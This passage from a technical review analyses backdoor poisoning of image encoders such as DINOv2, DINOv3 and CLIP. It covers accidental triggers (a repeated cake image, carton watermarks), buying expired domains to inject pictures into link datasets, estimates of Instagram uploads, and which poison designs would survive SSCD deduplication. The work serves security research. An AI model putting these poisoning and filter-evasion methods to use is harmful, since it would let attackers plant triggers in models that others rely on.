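where each term assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The laboratory results are about the third term, for small datasets and mostly small networks. By inserting the poisons themselves, the researchers set the first two terms to 1. They also brought the last term close to 1 by building a classifier that includes the target category and pasting the trigger onto its inputs. Since the biases in the third term run in both directions and nobody has measured their size for large encoders, they can't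 simply be assumed to cancel out.

Failed attacks don't give a probability either. An attack that works a quarter of the time could still fail in ten runs out of ten, and an attack that fails on a weak encoder might work on a better one.

The experiments don't establish how many poisons an attack needs, even on ImageNet-100. In the original study, about 650 poisons gave success rates between 0.3% and 74%, depending on the category, the patch and the training method. Any figure for DINOv3 would have to specify all three, plus the classifier and the success rate the attacker needs.

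## Patterns that encoders learned by accident from real data

In the laboratory studies, researchers chose a pattern and added it to the training data. Web pictures also contain repeated patterns that nobody planted, such as stock-photo watermarks, company logos and pictures that many sites reuse. If an encoder comes to depend on one of these, the pattern has passed from the web into the finished encoder without a researcher adding it to the data.

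### The birthday cake in Conceptual Captions

The accidental pattern most like a backdoor comes from Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of about 3 million web pictures with captions. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model on the 2.3 million pairs whose links still worked. They used an outlier detector to rank the pictures by how isolated their embeddings were, and inspected the highest-ranked ones. Besides placeholders for deleted images, they found many similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon." There were 798 of them, about 0.03% of the data.

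To test whether the cake worked as a trigger, they searched for a pattern that would make the model match any picture to that caption. The altered picture is

x′ = m·Δ + (1 − m)·x,

where x is the original picture, Δ is the pattern, and the mask m sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Over 250 steps, the search adjusts m and Δ to bring the embedding of x′ closer to the caption's, while a penalty on m favors covering less of the picture. The resulting pattern had a success rate of 92.4% on ImageNet test photographs. A second search, on a public model from the OpenCLIP project, produced a pattern that succeeded 98.9% of the time.

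A search like this can sometimes find a pattern that works on a model with no backdoor, so Huang and colleagues also ran it twice with "a photo of great white shark" as the target caption. Those patterns succeeded only 45% and 13% of the time. But the comparison was uneven, because the shark searches started from random patterns, whereas the cake search started from a real cake picture with the mask fully on. At first, the cake search therefore replaced each photograph with a cake, and any model that recognizes cakes would pass that test. The result depends on how much of the cake was left at the end, which the success rate doesn't measure. A fairer control would start from a captioned picture that occurs only once in the data.

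The count of 798 cake copies is believable, though. In the same study, a deliberately planted patch worked every time with about 230 poisons whose captions named the target. When the researchers put the patch only on pictures whose captions already mentioned the target, which is closer to the cake's situation, about 1,600 poisons succeeded 95% of the time with a ResNet-50 but only 19% of the time with a vision transformer, the type of network DINOv2 uses. The cake's count falls between those two, and both models in the cake test used a ResNet-50.

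Training also made 30 passes over the data, so the 798 cake pictures appeared about 24,000 times. The same number of pictures would appear about 11,000 times in DINOv2's training. The OpenCLIP model learned from a different collection, Conceptual 12M, and Huang and colleagues don't report how many cake pictures it contains, so its higher success rate can't be linked to a specific number of pictures.

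### The watermark on cardboard boxes

ImageNet contains an accidental version of the Rottweiler experiment. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that many training photographs in its "carton" category have Chinese characters across the center, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, reported that 43.8% of carton photographs have such a watermark or a web address. If the category has the usual 1,300 or so photographs, that is about 570, or 0.04% of ImageNet. The number of marked photographs and their share of the category are close to those in the Rottweiler experiment, but ImageNet is ten times as large as the dataset used there.

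Li, Evtimov and colleagues laid a watermark of semi-transparent Chinese text over every ImageNet validation photograph and compared networks' results on the watermarked and original versions. The table shows some of the networks they tested. None of the 50 original carton photographs has the watermark.

| Network | Pretraining data | Training with ImageNet labels | Change in accuracy | Average probability of "carton" | Extra cartons recognized, of 50 |
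|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | whole network | −26.7 points | 0.07% → 7.6% | 20 |
| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | linear classifier | −20.7 | 0.08% → 3.0% | 22 |
| MoCo v3, vision transformer | ImageNet | linear classifier | −16.0 | 0.09% → 2.1% | 11 |
| MAE, vision transformer | ImageNet | whole network | −4.6 | 0.09% → 0.8% | 12 |
| SEER | 1 billion Instagram pictures | whole network | −6.5 | 0.09% → 0.7% | 9 |
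| Same network type as SEER | none | whole network | −14.1 | 0.09% → 3.8% | 16 |
| CLIP, LAION-400M | 400 million captioned pictures | none | −4.9 | 0.05% → 0.08% | 6 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 2 billion captioned pictures | none | −3.6 | 0.06% → 0.09% | 8 |

The MoCo v3 encoders learned without labels, yet the watermark still raised the average probability of "carton" to 2–3%. That is close to the 2% success rate of the deliberate patch attack on the full ImageNet, although an average probability isn't quite the same as a success rate. The text in the test also differed from the text in the training pictures, so the pattern didn't have to match exactly. The Chinese text lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by 27 points, while Korean text in the same place lowered it by 12 and an English word by 6.

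Cartons account for only a small part of the lost accuracy. Some of the rest is probably due to the text covering the picture. But in *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet and found that Chinese watermarks also raised the scores for monitors, brooms, aprons and safes, among others. In one network, 285 of the 1,000 categories were sensitive to them. An attacker would want a trigger with a much more predictable effect.

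The MoCo v3 result has a more serious weakness as evidence about encoders, because its linear classifier learned from labeled ImageNet photographs that included the watermarked cartons. The encoder only had to represent the watermark, and the classifier could then learn from the labels to associate the watermark with "carton." In the backdoor experiments, the classifier learned from clean photographs, so the association between the trigger and the target class had to come from the encoder. Refitting the MoCo v3 classifier without the watermarked cartons would show how much of the association between watermark and carton the encoder had learned.

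Bykov and colleagues froze a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a new classifier on Caltech-256, a separate photo collection. Chinese watermarks still affected the scores for some of the new categories, and leaving out the 0.5% of the embedding's numbers most sensitive to the watermarks greatly weakened the effect. An encoder can therefore pass its sensitivity on to a classifier for other categories. However, this network had originally learned from ImageNet labels.

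### What happens with a billion pictures

SEER and the network of the same type in the table both trained on the labeled, watermarked cartons. The average probability of "carton" rose almost seven times as much in the network that had seen only ImageNet as in SEER. Pretraining on a billion other pictures may have protected SEER, perhaps by giving it better ways to recognize things than the watermark. But this comparison doesn't show whether SEER picked up any accidental triggers from Instagram.

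The CLIP models offer a better test of web data, because they classified the photographs without any training on ImageNet labels. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found similar watermarked cartons in LAION, the web collection on which these two models trained, and believe that the models learned the shortcut there. The watermark helped them recognize six to eight more of the 50 cartons. Over all validation photographs, however, it raised the average probability of "carton" by only 0.03 percentage points. A backdoor would have to make the models mistake other things, such as a goldfish, for a carton, and the watermark almost never did. The number of watermarked cartons in LAION is unknown, so the effect could be weak either because the pattern was rare or because the models were resistant to it.

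### Logos and people

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence about image-only encoders. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. The researchers studied public versions of CLIP and of two image-only encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching two views of the same picture. They traced which parts of a pair of pictures made the pictures' embeddings similar, and trained linear classifiers on the encoders' embeddings.

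Some of ImageNet's garbage trucks have a text logo in the lower left corner. When researchers added such a logo to all 400 test photographs of eight kinds of truck, CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and in 55% of its errors it mistook another kind of truck for a garbage truck. SimCLR lost only 0.3 points and Barlow Twins lost nothing. All the classifiers had learned from the same labeled photographs, so the difference must come from the encoders.

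The logo's position may explain why the image-only encoders ignored it. Random crops often cut off a corner, and the patch attack almost stopped working when the patch was in only one view. The carton watermark runs across the center, so it is harder to crop out. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), carton photographs also often have a web address or a date in the bottom right corner. Testing the MoCo v3 encoders with only that corner text would show whether position matters within a single category.

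The image-only encoders had a different weakness, responding mainly to the person in photographs of people holding fish. Barlow Twins' accuracy fell from 83.1% on all fish photographs to 75.6% on those with people, and SimCLR's fell from 82.2% to 78.6%, in a test that gave less weight to the most common kinds of fish. More than 70% of each encoder's wrong answers were one of the six kinds of fish that most often appear with people, compared with 55% for a network trained with labels. But SimCLR did just as badly on photographs without people (78.4%), so people may not explain its drop. Barlow Twins got 81.1% of those right, so the evidence that people caused its drop is stronger.

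Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training method more than the data. An encoder trained to match two crops of a picture can do so easily by using a person in the middle, and one trained to match pictures with captions can do so easily by using a logo. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different pictures than the other two encoders, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

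Some newer studies add the pattern on purpose, which makes the results easier to interpret but tells us less about the web. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, includes DINOv2 but adds watermarks only when training the downstream classifier. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a network learned to recognize birds from photographs in which both the background and a stock-photo watermark usually indicated the right answer. Training it to ignore either clue made it rely more on the other. The effect of an accidental pattern therefore depends partly on what other clues the network can use, so counting how often the pattern appears isn't enough to predict its effect.

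### Frequency is a poor guide

In the cases where a pattern's frequency is known, frequency and effect don't follow a simple rule. Linhardt and colleagues studied a collection of skin photographs in which colored patches appeared in only 1.5% of the pictures of ordinary moles. Adding a patch to every test picture lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than 10 points, though this may be partly because the patch covered some of the skin. By contrast, a gray frame around 2.8% of ImageNet's mountain bike pictures had only a small effect. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) describes a classifier that learned to associate text with Granny Smith apples. Of the 1,300 training pictures of these apples, 90 had a watermark, 53 of them from the same stock-photo company.

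All three classifiers learned from labels, so these figures can't serve as thresholds for image-only encoders. But they suggest that the kind of pattern matters a lot. Linhardt and colleagues tested this directly by adding different accidental clues to pictures of handwritten digits. A small mark in the corner or a missing lower half misled the network more than blur or a change of color.

### The patterns nobody noticed

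These cases can't show how often repeated patterns become triggers, because researchers mostly look for and publish the ones that do. Huang and colleagues examined only the top of their ranked list, and Linhardt and colleagues chose their two ImageNet patterns because the effects were easy to reproduce. The published result about the cake would be the same whether it was one of 1,000 pictures repeated that often in Conceptual Captions or one of only two. The share that became triggers could be as low as one in 1,000 in the first case, but would be at least one in two in the second.

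Some accidental triggers probably also go unnoticed. Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier for chest X-rays on an encoder trained on captioned medical images. The classifier was 88.6% accurate overall, but in the part of the test set drawn from many sources, it wrongly found COVID-19 in 40% of the X-rays from patients without the disease. This happened because the encoder responded to text printed on the X-rays. Without a breakdown by source, the overall accuracy would have hidden the problem.

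Accidental patterns could make a deliberate attack look either harder or easier than it is. An attacker could choose a more effective pattern than the cake or the carton watermark, which nobody designed to fool an encoder. But an attacker has to choose the pattern in advance, whereas researchers could search a finished model for any pattern that happened to work.

A systematic study could use existing web data without adding poisons. Researchers could list every picture that occurs more than, say, 100 times in Conceptual Captions, train an image-only encoder on the collection, and paste a small piece of each repeated picture onto unrelated photographs. They could then measure how far each piece moved the photographs' embeddings toward that of the picture it came from, and compare the results with those for pieces of pictures that occur only once. Reporting every result, including the failures,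 would show how the effect changes with the number of copies.

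## Whether an attacker's pictures reach the training pool

The cake pictures and the watermarked cartons were already on the web when somebody collected the data. An attacker has to get pictures into the collection on purpose, and how to do that depends on where the collector gets pictures. The encoders discussed here learned from pictures found through published lists of links, on crawled web pages and on Instagram.

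### Buying a way into a published list

Billions of pictures are expensive to store, and handing out copies raises privacy and copyright problems. Many dataset maintainers therefore publish only a list of web addresses, usually with a caption for each picture, and users download the pictures from the original websites. The best-known list has more than 5 billion links, and *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that ten computers can download all the pictures in a week.

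Users may download the pictures long after the maintainers looked at them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker can exploit this delay by buying domains that their owners have let expire. The buyer then controls what every old link to those sites returns. Because the list of links is public, the attacker knows which domains to buy.

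To measure the exposure, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centers in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable only if a registrar was also selling it. They then ranked the buyable domains by pictures per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy.

| List | Links | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Pictures for $1,000 |
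|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | about 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en (part of LAION-5B) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 230,000 |

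At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to buy 0.01% of LAION-400M. That is about 41,000 pictures, more than 60 times the number of poisons in the Rottweiler experiment. But even $1,000 would buy only about 0.05% of the dataset, and at that fraction the original patch attack had almost stopped working on ImageNet-100.

Older lists generally contain more expired domains, but new ones are exposed too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could buy expired domains covering 0.1% of it for less than $1,000, because collecting the list had taken nearly a year and some sites had disappeared by then. CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion links introduced in *DataComp* (2023), probably has many dead domains by now, since *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that its links come from crawls made between 2014 and 2022.

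This kind of attack affects only people who download the pictures after the attacker has bought the domains. To count such downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a visitor requested at least 90% of that dataset's pictures on those domains. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

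They also replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the data, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A CLIP-style model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. This attack used no trigger, and the captions contributed to its success. Someone who buys a domain can't change the captions on the list, so they had to pick links whose captions already suited the attack.

### What a content hash can stop

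Carlini and colleagues propose checking each picture with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the exact contents of a file. The maintainer publishes a hash of each picture next to its link, and the download program discards any file whose hash doesn't match. A picture from an attacker who has bought the domain would fail this check.

After the team warned the maintainers, six of the lists added hashes, including LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. CommonPool includes hashes too, and *DataComp* describes them as a safeguard against poisoning. But three lists published after the team's findings first appeared, including OBELISC with 353 million pictures, had no hashes.

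Checking the hashes also shrinks the dataset. Of the 3.3 million original pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore discard about 62% of the pictures that users could still download, presumably mostly because websites had resized or recompressed them. Looser hashes tolerate such changes, but an attacker can design a picture to fool them. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids the problem by storing the pictures themselves, which is easier with pictures in the public domain.

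A matching hash shows only that a picture hasn't changed since the maintainer recorded the hash. If the picture on the page was already poisoned at that point, its hash will still match.

### Where the encoders' pictures came from

Buying domains would work just as well against an image-only encoder if its makers download images from a public list of links. OpenLVD200M builds on existing web collections of this kind, and Siméoni and colleagues mention another image-only encoder trained on open datasets. The attacker would also have more links to choose from, because captions wouldn't matter.

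Swapping a picture after publication also bypasses the maintainers' earlier filtering. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that LAION's makers discarded about 90% of their candidates because the picture and caption matched poorly. They checked the original picture, so the replacement doesn't have to match the caption. A team that downloads the list and then curates it again would still check the replacement.

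For DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues extracted picture links from a public archive of crawled web pages. They dropped links to unsafe or restricted domains, downloaded the pictures, removed duplicates and sexual content, and blurred identifiable faces, which left 1.2 billion pictures in the raw pool. Meta released the models and the code but not the list of links, so nobody else can download a poisoned version of the same data.

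However, Meta itself may have been exposed for a while. Some domains had probably expired between the crawl and the download, and an attacker could have found them by extracting links from the same public archive. Without the final list, the attacker couldn't have known which links Meta would use. They would also have had to act before DINOv2's release in 2023, since buying domains now can't change that encoder.

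DINOv3's pool came from Instagram, so an attacker would need accounts there rather than domains. The posts had passed Instagram's moderation, which is meant to keep out harmful content, but moderators are unlikely to look for a photograph of a dog with a colored square on it. Posting thousands of similar pictures from a few accounts might attract more attention than the pictures themselves.

Siméoni and colleagues don't explain how Meta chose the pool's roughly 17 billion pictures, so it is hard to estimate how many uploads an attacker would need. Suppose Meta picked them at random from ten times as many public pictures, and curation then kept poisoned pictures at the same rate as everything else, about one in ten. One upload in 100 would reach the training set. The low estimate of 11,000 poisons would then take 1.1 million uploads, or 1,000 pictures from each of 1,100 accounts. An organized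 group could plausibly manage that, but the high estimate of 8.4 million poisons would take 840 million uploads.

| Source of the pictures | Examples | What the attacker needs | When the attacker has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list of links | corpora built on LAION or DFN | expired domains on the list | before any new download |
| Crawled web pages | DINOv2 | pages that the crawler visits, or expired domains they link to | before Meta's download |
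| Public Instagram posts | SEER, DINOv3 | accounts with public posts | before Meta drew the pool |

Unlike ordinary website owners, an attacker with crawlable pages has a reason to make sure that the pictures download properly. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a 2026 download of part of the DataComp data, in which 76.1% of the links passed the download stage but only 39.6% of all links gave usable images. Most of the pictures lost after the download stage were less than 256 pixels on their shorter side. An attacker can keep the website running and make every picture large enough. If all the poisons pass, their fraction of the data rises by a factor of about 2.5 before curation begins.

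### What happened to planted text

Nobody seems to have measured what share of planted pictures reaches a training pool, but there are measurements for text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), the researchers estimate how often a comment on somebody else's web page would end up in a language model's training data. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

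P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured).

Whether an attacker's text reaches the training pool depends on the chance that a page lets outsiders add text, the chance that the added text is still there after software extracts the page's main text, and the chance that the page then passes the filters.

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 crawled pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments in stored copies with their own text. Extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters, so an estimated 0.13% of crawled pages would carry an attacker's comment into the training set. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set, the number that worked for Souly and colleagues, would have to try about 190,000 pages.

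This figure includes pages without comments, which an attacker could skip. Among pages with comments, about 4% of attempts would succeed, and 250 documents would take only about 6,300 comments. But the team didn't post anything on live websites, so the estimate doesn't account for comments that spam filters and moderators would have deleted.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked text that opponents of AI had put online. Some run tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Others send crawlers to Poison Fountain, a service that produces text and code with deliberate errors. Common Crawl, a public web archive, stored 564 distinct documents from three such sites in the first half of 2026.

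The researchers ran the archived pages through the filters of FineWeb, a training set for language models. The filters kept 3.0% of the pages from a tarpit called Nepenthes but 69.1% of those from a tarpit that a blogger had built. Much of the difference seems to come from the format. When they put their own generated text into a rebuilt version of the blogger's page layout, 91.9% of the pages passed. Only 16.4% passed when the paragraphs had no punctuation at the end.

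Code from Poison Fountain passed filtering even more often. The filters of StarCoder2, a code model, accepted 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files, although two thirds of a hand-checked sample of the Poison Fountain code contained errors. The researchers collected most of this code directly from Poison Fountain, so the result indicates how much would pass the filters if somebody uploaded it to GitHub, not how much is already in a training set.

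### Why picture filters may behave differently

None of these percentages carries over directly to pictures. Many comment sections don't accept pictures, which would lower the first HalfLife probability. The second could be higher, because a pipeline like DINOv2's collects links from image tags and doesn't have to separate the main text from the rest of the page. The third depends on the filters, which are completely different for pictures. For instance, the English-language filter in the HalfLife test removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, but an image-only pipeline doesn't need a language filter.

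An attacker probably can't use advertisements to get pictures into the training pool. Graf and colleagues found that advertisements didn't work for text, because scripts insert them after the page loads and Common Crawl stores the page without running scripts. Pictures in those advertisements would be missing from the stored page too.

The basic picture filters look for small files, sexual content and duplicates. A photograph of a Rottweiler with a patch on it would pass the first two checks. In this respect it is more like the faulty code, which looks normal to a filter, than the tarpit text. A filter that compares pictures with captions would probably accept it too, since the picture still shows a Rottweiler and the attacker can write a suitable caption.

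Some processing could damage the trigger without removing the picture. CommonPool's makers shrank large pictures to at most 512 pixels on the longer side, which should leave a visible patch intact but might weaken a faint pattern. CommonPool's download program also blurs faces by default, as DINOv2's pipeline did, so a trigger worn on the face would be blurred too. But Hong and colleagues estimate that CommonPool's face detector misses at least 100 million pictures of real faces.

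Curation is a bigger difference. The text filters in these studies mostly evaluate each document by itself, apart from removing duplicates. The DINO pipelines also select pictures by their similarity to others, which could remove poisoned ones or favor them.

### Attacks that people have actually carried out

These findings show what an attacker could do. But in a 2023 talk with the same title as the domain study, Carlini pointed out that there were almost no "real" attacks, despite about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning.

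Carlini and colleagues looked for a real attack in two of their datasets by searching for domains that had changed hands since the list of pictures was published and now returned different pictures. In Conceptual Captions 3M, among domains with more than ten pictures, they found one clear case. The buyer was a domain speculator whose site returned an advertisement for every picture requested.

LAION-400M was harder to check because 183 million of its pictures, on 4.2 million domains, had changed within nine months of its release. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and found nothing malicious. They could easily have missed an attack on a few of the remaining domains. Their search also couldn't have found poisoned pictures that were on an attacker's own website from the beginning, and it doesn't cover anything after August 2022.

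There is now a confirmed case of planted material in a released text training set. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched two of the crawls behind FineWeb, with more than 443 million documents, and found one page of gibberish from Nepenthes, a tarpit meant mainly to waste crawlers' time. The page's download time matched the archived copy's to the second. One such page is unlikely to do any harm, but it did get through a real pipeline.

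The closest equivalent for pictures is Glaze and Nightshade, free tools that artists use to make small changes to their pictures before publishing them. Glaze is meant to stop image generators from copying an artist's style, while Nightshade is meant to teach them false associations. Fewer than 100 Nightshade pictures can corrupt how the generator Stable Diffusion XL responds to a particular prompt, according to research that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite. Later work found that such protections weaken when developers adapt their training or enlarge the pictures before training.

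People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024, so people are clearly interested in poisoning image models. But the download count doesn't measure how many altered pictures they published. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues left Nightshade out of their measurements because pictures would have needed a separate pipeline. The number of altered pictures in any large training set is unknown.

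The effect of Nightshade pictures on image-only encoders is uncertain too. Nightshade targets generators that learn to connect pictures with words, and it doesn't plant a trigger that an attacker could later use on a classifier. DINOv2 came out before Nightshade, so its training data can't contain Nightshade pictures. DINOv3's training data could, because it includes Instagram posts and artists post there, but Siméoni and colleagues don't give the dates of the posts they used.

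## Deduplication and copy detection as a filter on poisons

Planted pictures that reach a raw pool still have to get through deduplication, the removal of repeated pictures before training. Web pools contain many repeats because websites copy, crop and resize one another's photographs. Teams remove the repeats to save computing and to keep popular pictures from dominating the training set. Deduplication may also happen to stop some attacks, because many reuse the same material.

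### Three ways to find a copy

Exact hashing computes a short code from the contents of a file. Identical files get the same code, but changing one pixel produces a completely different one, so this method finds only unaltered copies.

Perceptual hashing computes the code from the picture's rough appearance. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe a common version, pHash, which they used to clean a set of pictures for training image generators. pHash shrinks a picture to 32 by 32 gray pixels, breaks it down into patterns from coarse to fine, and uses one bit for each of the 64 coarsest patterns to record whether it is stronger or weaker than their median. Copies should differ in only a few of these 64 bits. Recompressing or resizing a picture barely changes the code, but flipping or cropping it can change many bits. Unrelated pictures can also have nearly the same code.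 Aubin and colleagues found a shoe and a memory card, each on a white background, in a group of pictures whose codes were about one bit apart.

Learned copy detection uses a neural network instead. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, present SSCD, the detector used to clean DINOv2's data. They count two images as copies only if both come from the same original, so two photographs of the same Rottweiler aren't copies. SSCD is trained contrastively, with an extra loss term that pushes each embedding away from its nearest neighbor among other images. It should therefore give photographs of two Rottweilers distinct embeddings, whereas an encoder like DINOv2 should give them similar ones.

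SSCD learns to ignore the edits made to pictures during its training. The training program flips, crops and blurs pictures, changes their colors, and converts them to grayscale. It also rotates some, compresses them, and adds text or emoji. In a small share of cases, it blends two pictures or pastes a rectangle from one into another, and SSCD learns to match the result to both sources.

This training makes SSCD much better than PDQ, a perceptual hash from Meta, at matching cropped pictures to their originals. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) searched for the originals of altered pictures among about 99,000 images. When they cropped pictures to 70% of their width and height, SSCD ranked the original first 98% of the time, while PDQ never did. Pasting a picture at half size onto another photograph defeated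 every perceptual hash, and the best learned detector, which wasn't SSCD, found only 58% of the originals. Pizzi and colleagues also warn that SSCD has trouble when the copied part fills only a small region.

### How DINOv2 removed copies

After a first cleaning with a simple hash, Oquab and colleagues computed SSCD embeddings for the 1.3 billion pictures in their pool. For each picture, they found the 64 others with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings pointing the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles. They linked two pictures if their similarity was above 0.6.

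Oquab and colleagues then grouped the linked pictures into connected components, where a chain of links is enough to put two pictures in the same group. If A and B have a similarity of 0.7, and B and C have 0.65, all three belong together, even if A and C have only 0.4. They kept one picture from each group, which left 1.1 billion.

DINOv2's threshold of 0.6 is fairly loose. Aubin and colleagues used 0.75 and checked pairs by eye, finding that those above the threshold were consistently copies and those below it were only related, such as different frames from one series. DINOv2's pipeline therefore probably merged some pictures that weren't copies, although the two teams may have used different versions of SSCD.

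Next, Oquab and colleagues compared the remaining pool with the datasets they planned to use for evaluation, including their training pictures. This time, they linked pictures with a similarity of at least 0.45. If a group contained a picture from these datasets, they discarded all the web pictures in the group without keeping a representative, which left 744 million web pictures.

This second comparison removed 356 million web pictures, almost a third of the pool. The low threshold and the chains probably removed many pictures that only resembled test material. A poison could be removed the same way if a chain of similar pictures linked it to an evaluation picture.

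These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text instead gives a pool of 1.2 billion and mentions removing copies only of test and validation pictures. Whether copies of training pictures were also removed matters for attacks that reuse ImageNet's training photographs. The rest of this section follows the appendix because it is much more detailed.

### Patched ImageNet pictures

Saha and colleagues made their poisons by pasting a patch onto training photographs from ImageNet, which is one of DINOv2's evaluation datasets. If an attacker had put the 650 patched Rottweiler photographs on the web and they had reached DINOv2's pool, the comparison with evaluation pictures should have removed them.

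A simplified model shows how wide the margin is. Suppose the embedding of a picture made of two parts is

z = √w · p + √(1 − w) · q,

where p and q are the embeddings of the parts, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other, and w is the weight of the first part. The similarity between z and a picture showing only the first part is then √w. The patch covers about 5% of the picture. If its weight matches its area, the photograph has a weight of 0.95, and the patched copy has a similarity of about 0.97 to the original. Even if the patch had half the weight, the similarity would be 0.71, still far above 0.45.

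Real embeddings don't add up this neatly, but SSCD's training suggests the same conclusion. SSCD was trained to ignore emoji pasted onto photographs, and a colored square is much like an emoji.

Oquab and colleagues also added 14.2 million pictures from a larger version of ImageNet directly to the training set, so the clean photographs could enter that way while the patched copies stayed out. If the main text is right that the comparison left out training pictures, the patched copies would have gone through only the search for copies within the pool.

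The usual laboratory poisoning method would probably fail against DINOv2 because of how the training data is filtered, not how the encoder learns. But this filtering protects only against poisons made from known images, and an attacker doesn't need to use ImageNet.

### 650 photographs or 650 composites

Two hypothetical attackers each get 650 poisons into the pool. One takes 650 new photographs of different Rottweilers and adds the same small patch to each. The other cuts the dogs out of three pictures and pastes each onto about 217 backgrounds, as in CorruptEncoder, so that the dog fills roughly half of each composite. The estimates that follow come from reasoning, not measurement.

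In the simplified model, two pictures that share a part of weight w but are otherwise unrelated have a similarity of w, so the patch alone would give two of the new photographs a similarity of only 0.05. Two photographs of Rottweilers have more in common than the patch, but if their similarity would be 0.3 without it, adding it raises the similarity only to about 0.34. Deduplication should therefore treat most of the photographs as different pictures.

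SSCD's training to ignore overlays may even help this attacker. It lets the detector match a patched photograph to its original, but it also means that the trigger patch, the one thing all 650 poisons share, adds little to the measured similarity between two photographs.

Deduplication would still remove some new photographs. Pizzi and colleagues note that SSCD may treat different photographs of the same scene as copies. Hundreds of photographs of a few dogs in one yard could therefore form large groups, especially at a threshold of 0.6.

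Composites are much more exposed. If the dog accounts for half of the embedding, two composites of the same dog have a similarity of about 0.5, just under the 0.6 threshold for a link. But real similarities vary around that figure, and some pairs will have similar backgrounds. Chains of links can join all 217 composites of one dog even if only a small fraction of their 23,436 pairs are linked. If a random 4% of the pairs were linked, each composite would have about nine links, and all 217 would have about a 97% chance of ending up in one group.

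This is even more likely if the source picture is also in the pool. If that picture shows little besides the dog, its similarity to each composite is about √0.5, or 0.71, so every composite would link to it directly. The pipeline would then keep one picture from the whole group, possibly the harmless source. The 650 composites could shrink to three pictures or fewer.

However, the links might not be random. Composites with similar backgrounds could form many small groups instead of one large one, which would leave dozens in the dataset. If SSCD gave the dogs much less weight than their area suggests, most of the composites could pass the filter. The poor results for pictures pasted at half size make this a real possibility.

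A third attacker might download Rottweiler photographs from the web and patch them. The clean originals are probably also in the pool, and SSCD should match each poison to its original. Oquab and colleagues don't say how they chose which copy to keep. If they chose at random, a poison would survive half the time with one clean copy in the pool and a fifth of the time with four. Aubin and colleagues instead kept the copy with the best resolution and aesthetic score, a rule an attacker could predict.

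The table gives rough estimates for all these cases. Every row except the first assumes that no poison resembles an evaluation picture closely enough for the pipeline to discard it.

| How the attacker makes 650 poisons | Left after removing copies within the pool | Left after comparison with evaluation pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on ImageNet training photographs | up to 650 | about 0 |
| Patch on web photographs, one clean copy of each in the pool | about 325 | about 325 |
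| Patch on new photographs of different dogs | about 650 | about 650 |
| Composites of three source pictures | 3 or fewer if the chains hold, up to 650 if not | the same |

Deduplication can also strengthen an attack by raising the poisons' share of the pool. Together, the two comparisons shrank the pool from 1.3 billion pictures to 744 million. If an attack used 650 new photographs and all of them survived, their share would rise by a factor of about 1.75. If it used 650 composites and only three survived, their share would fall by more than 99%, to about 0.008 times its original value (3/650 × 1.75).

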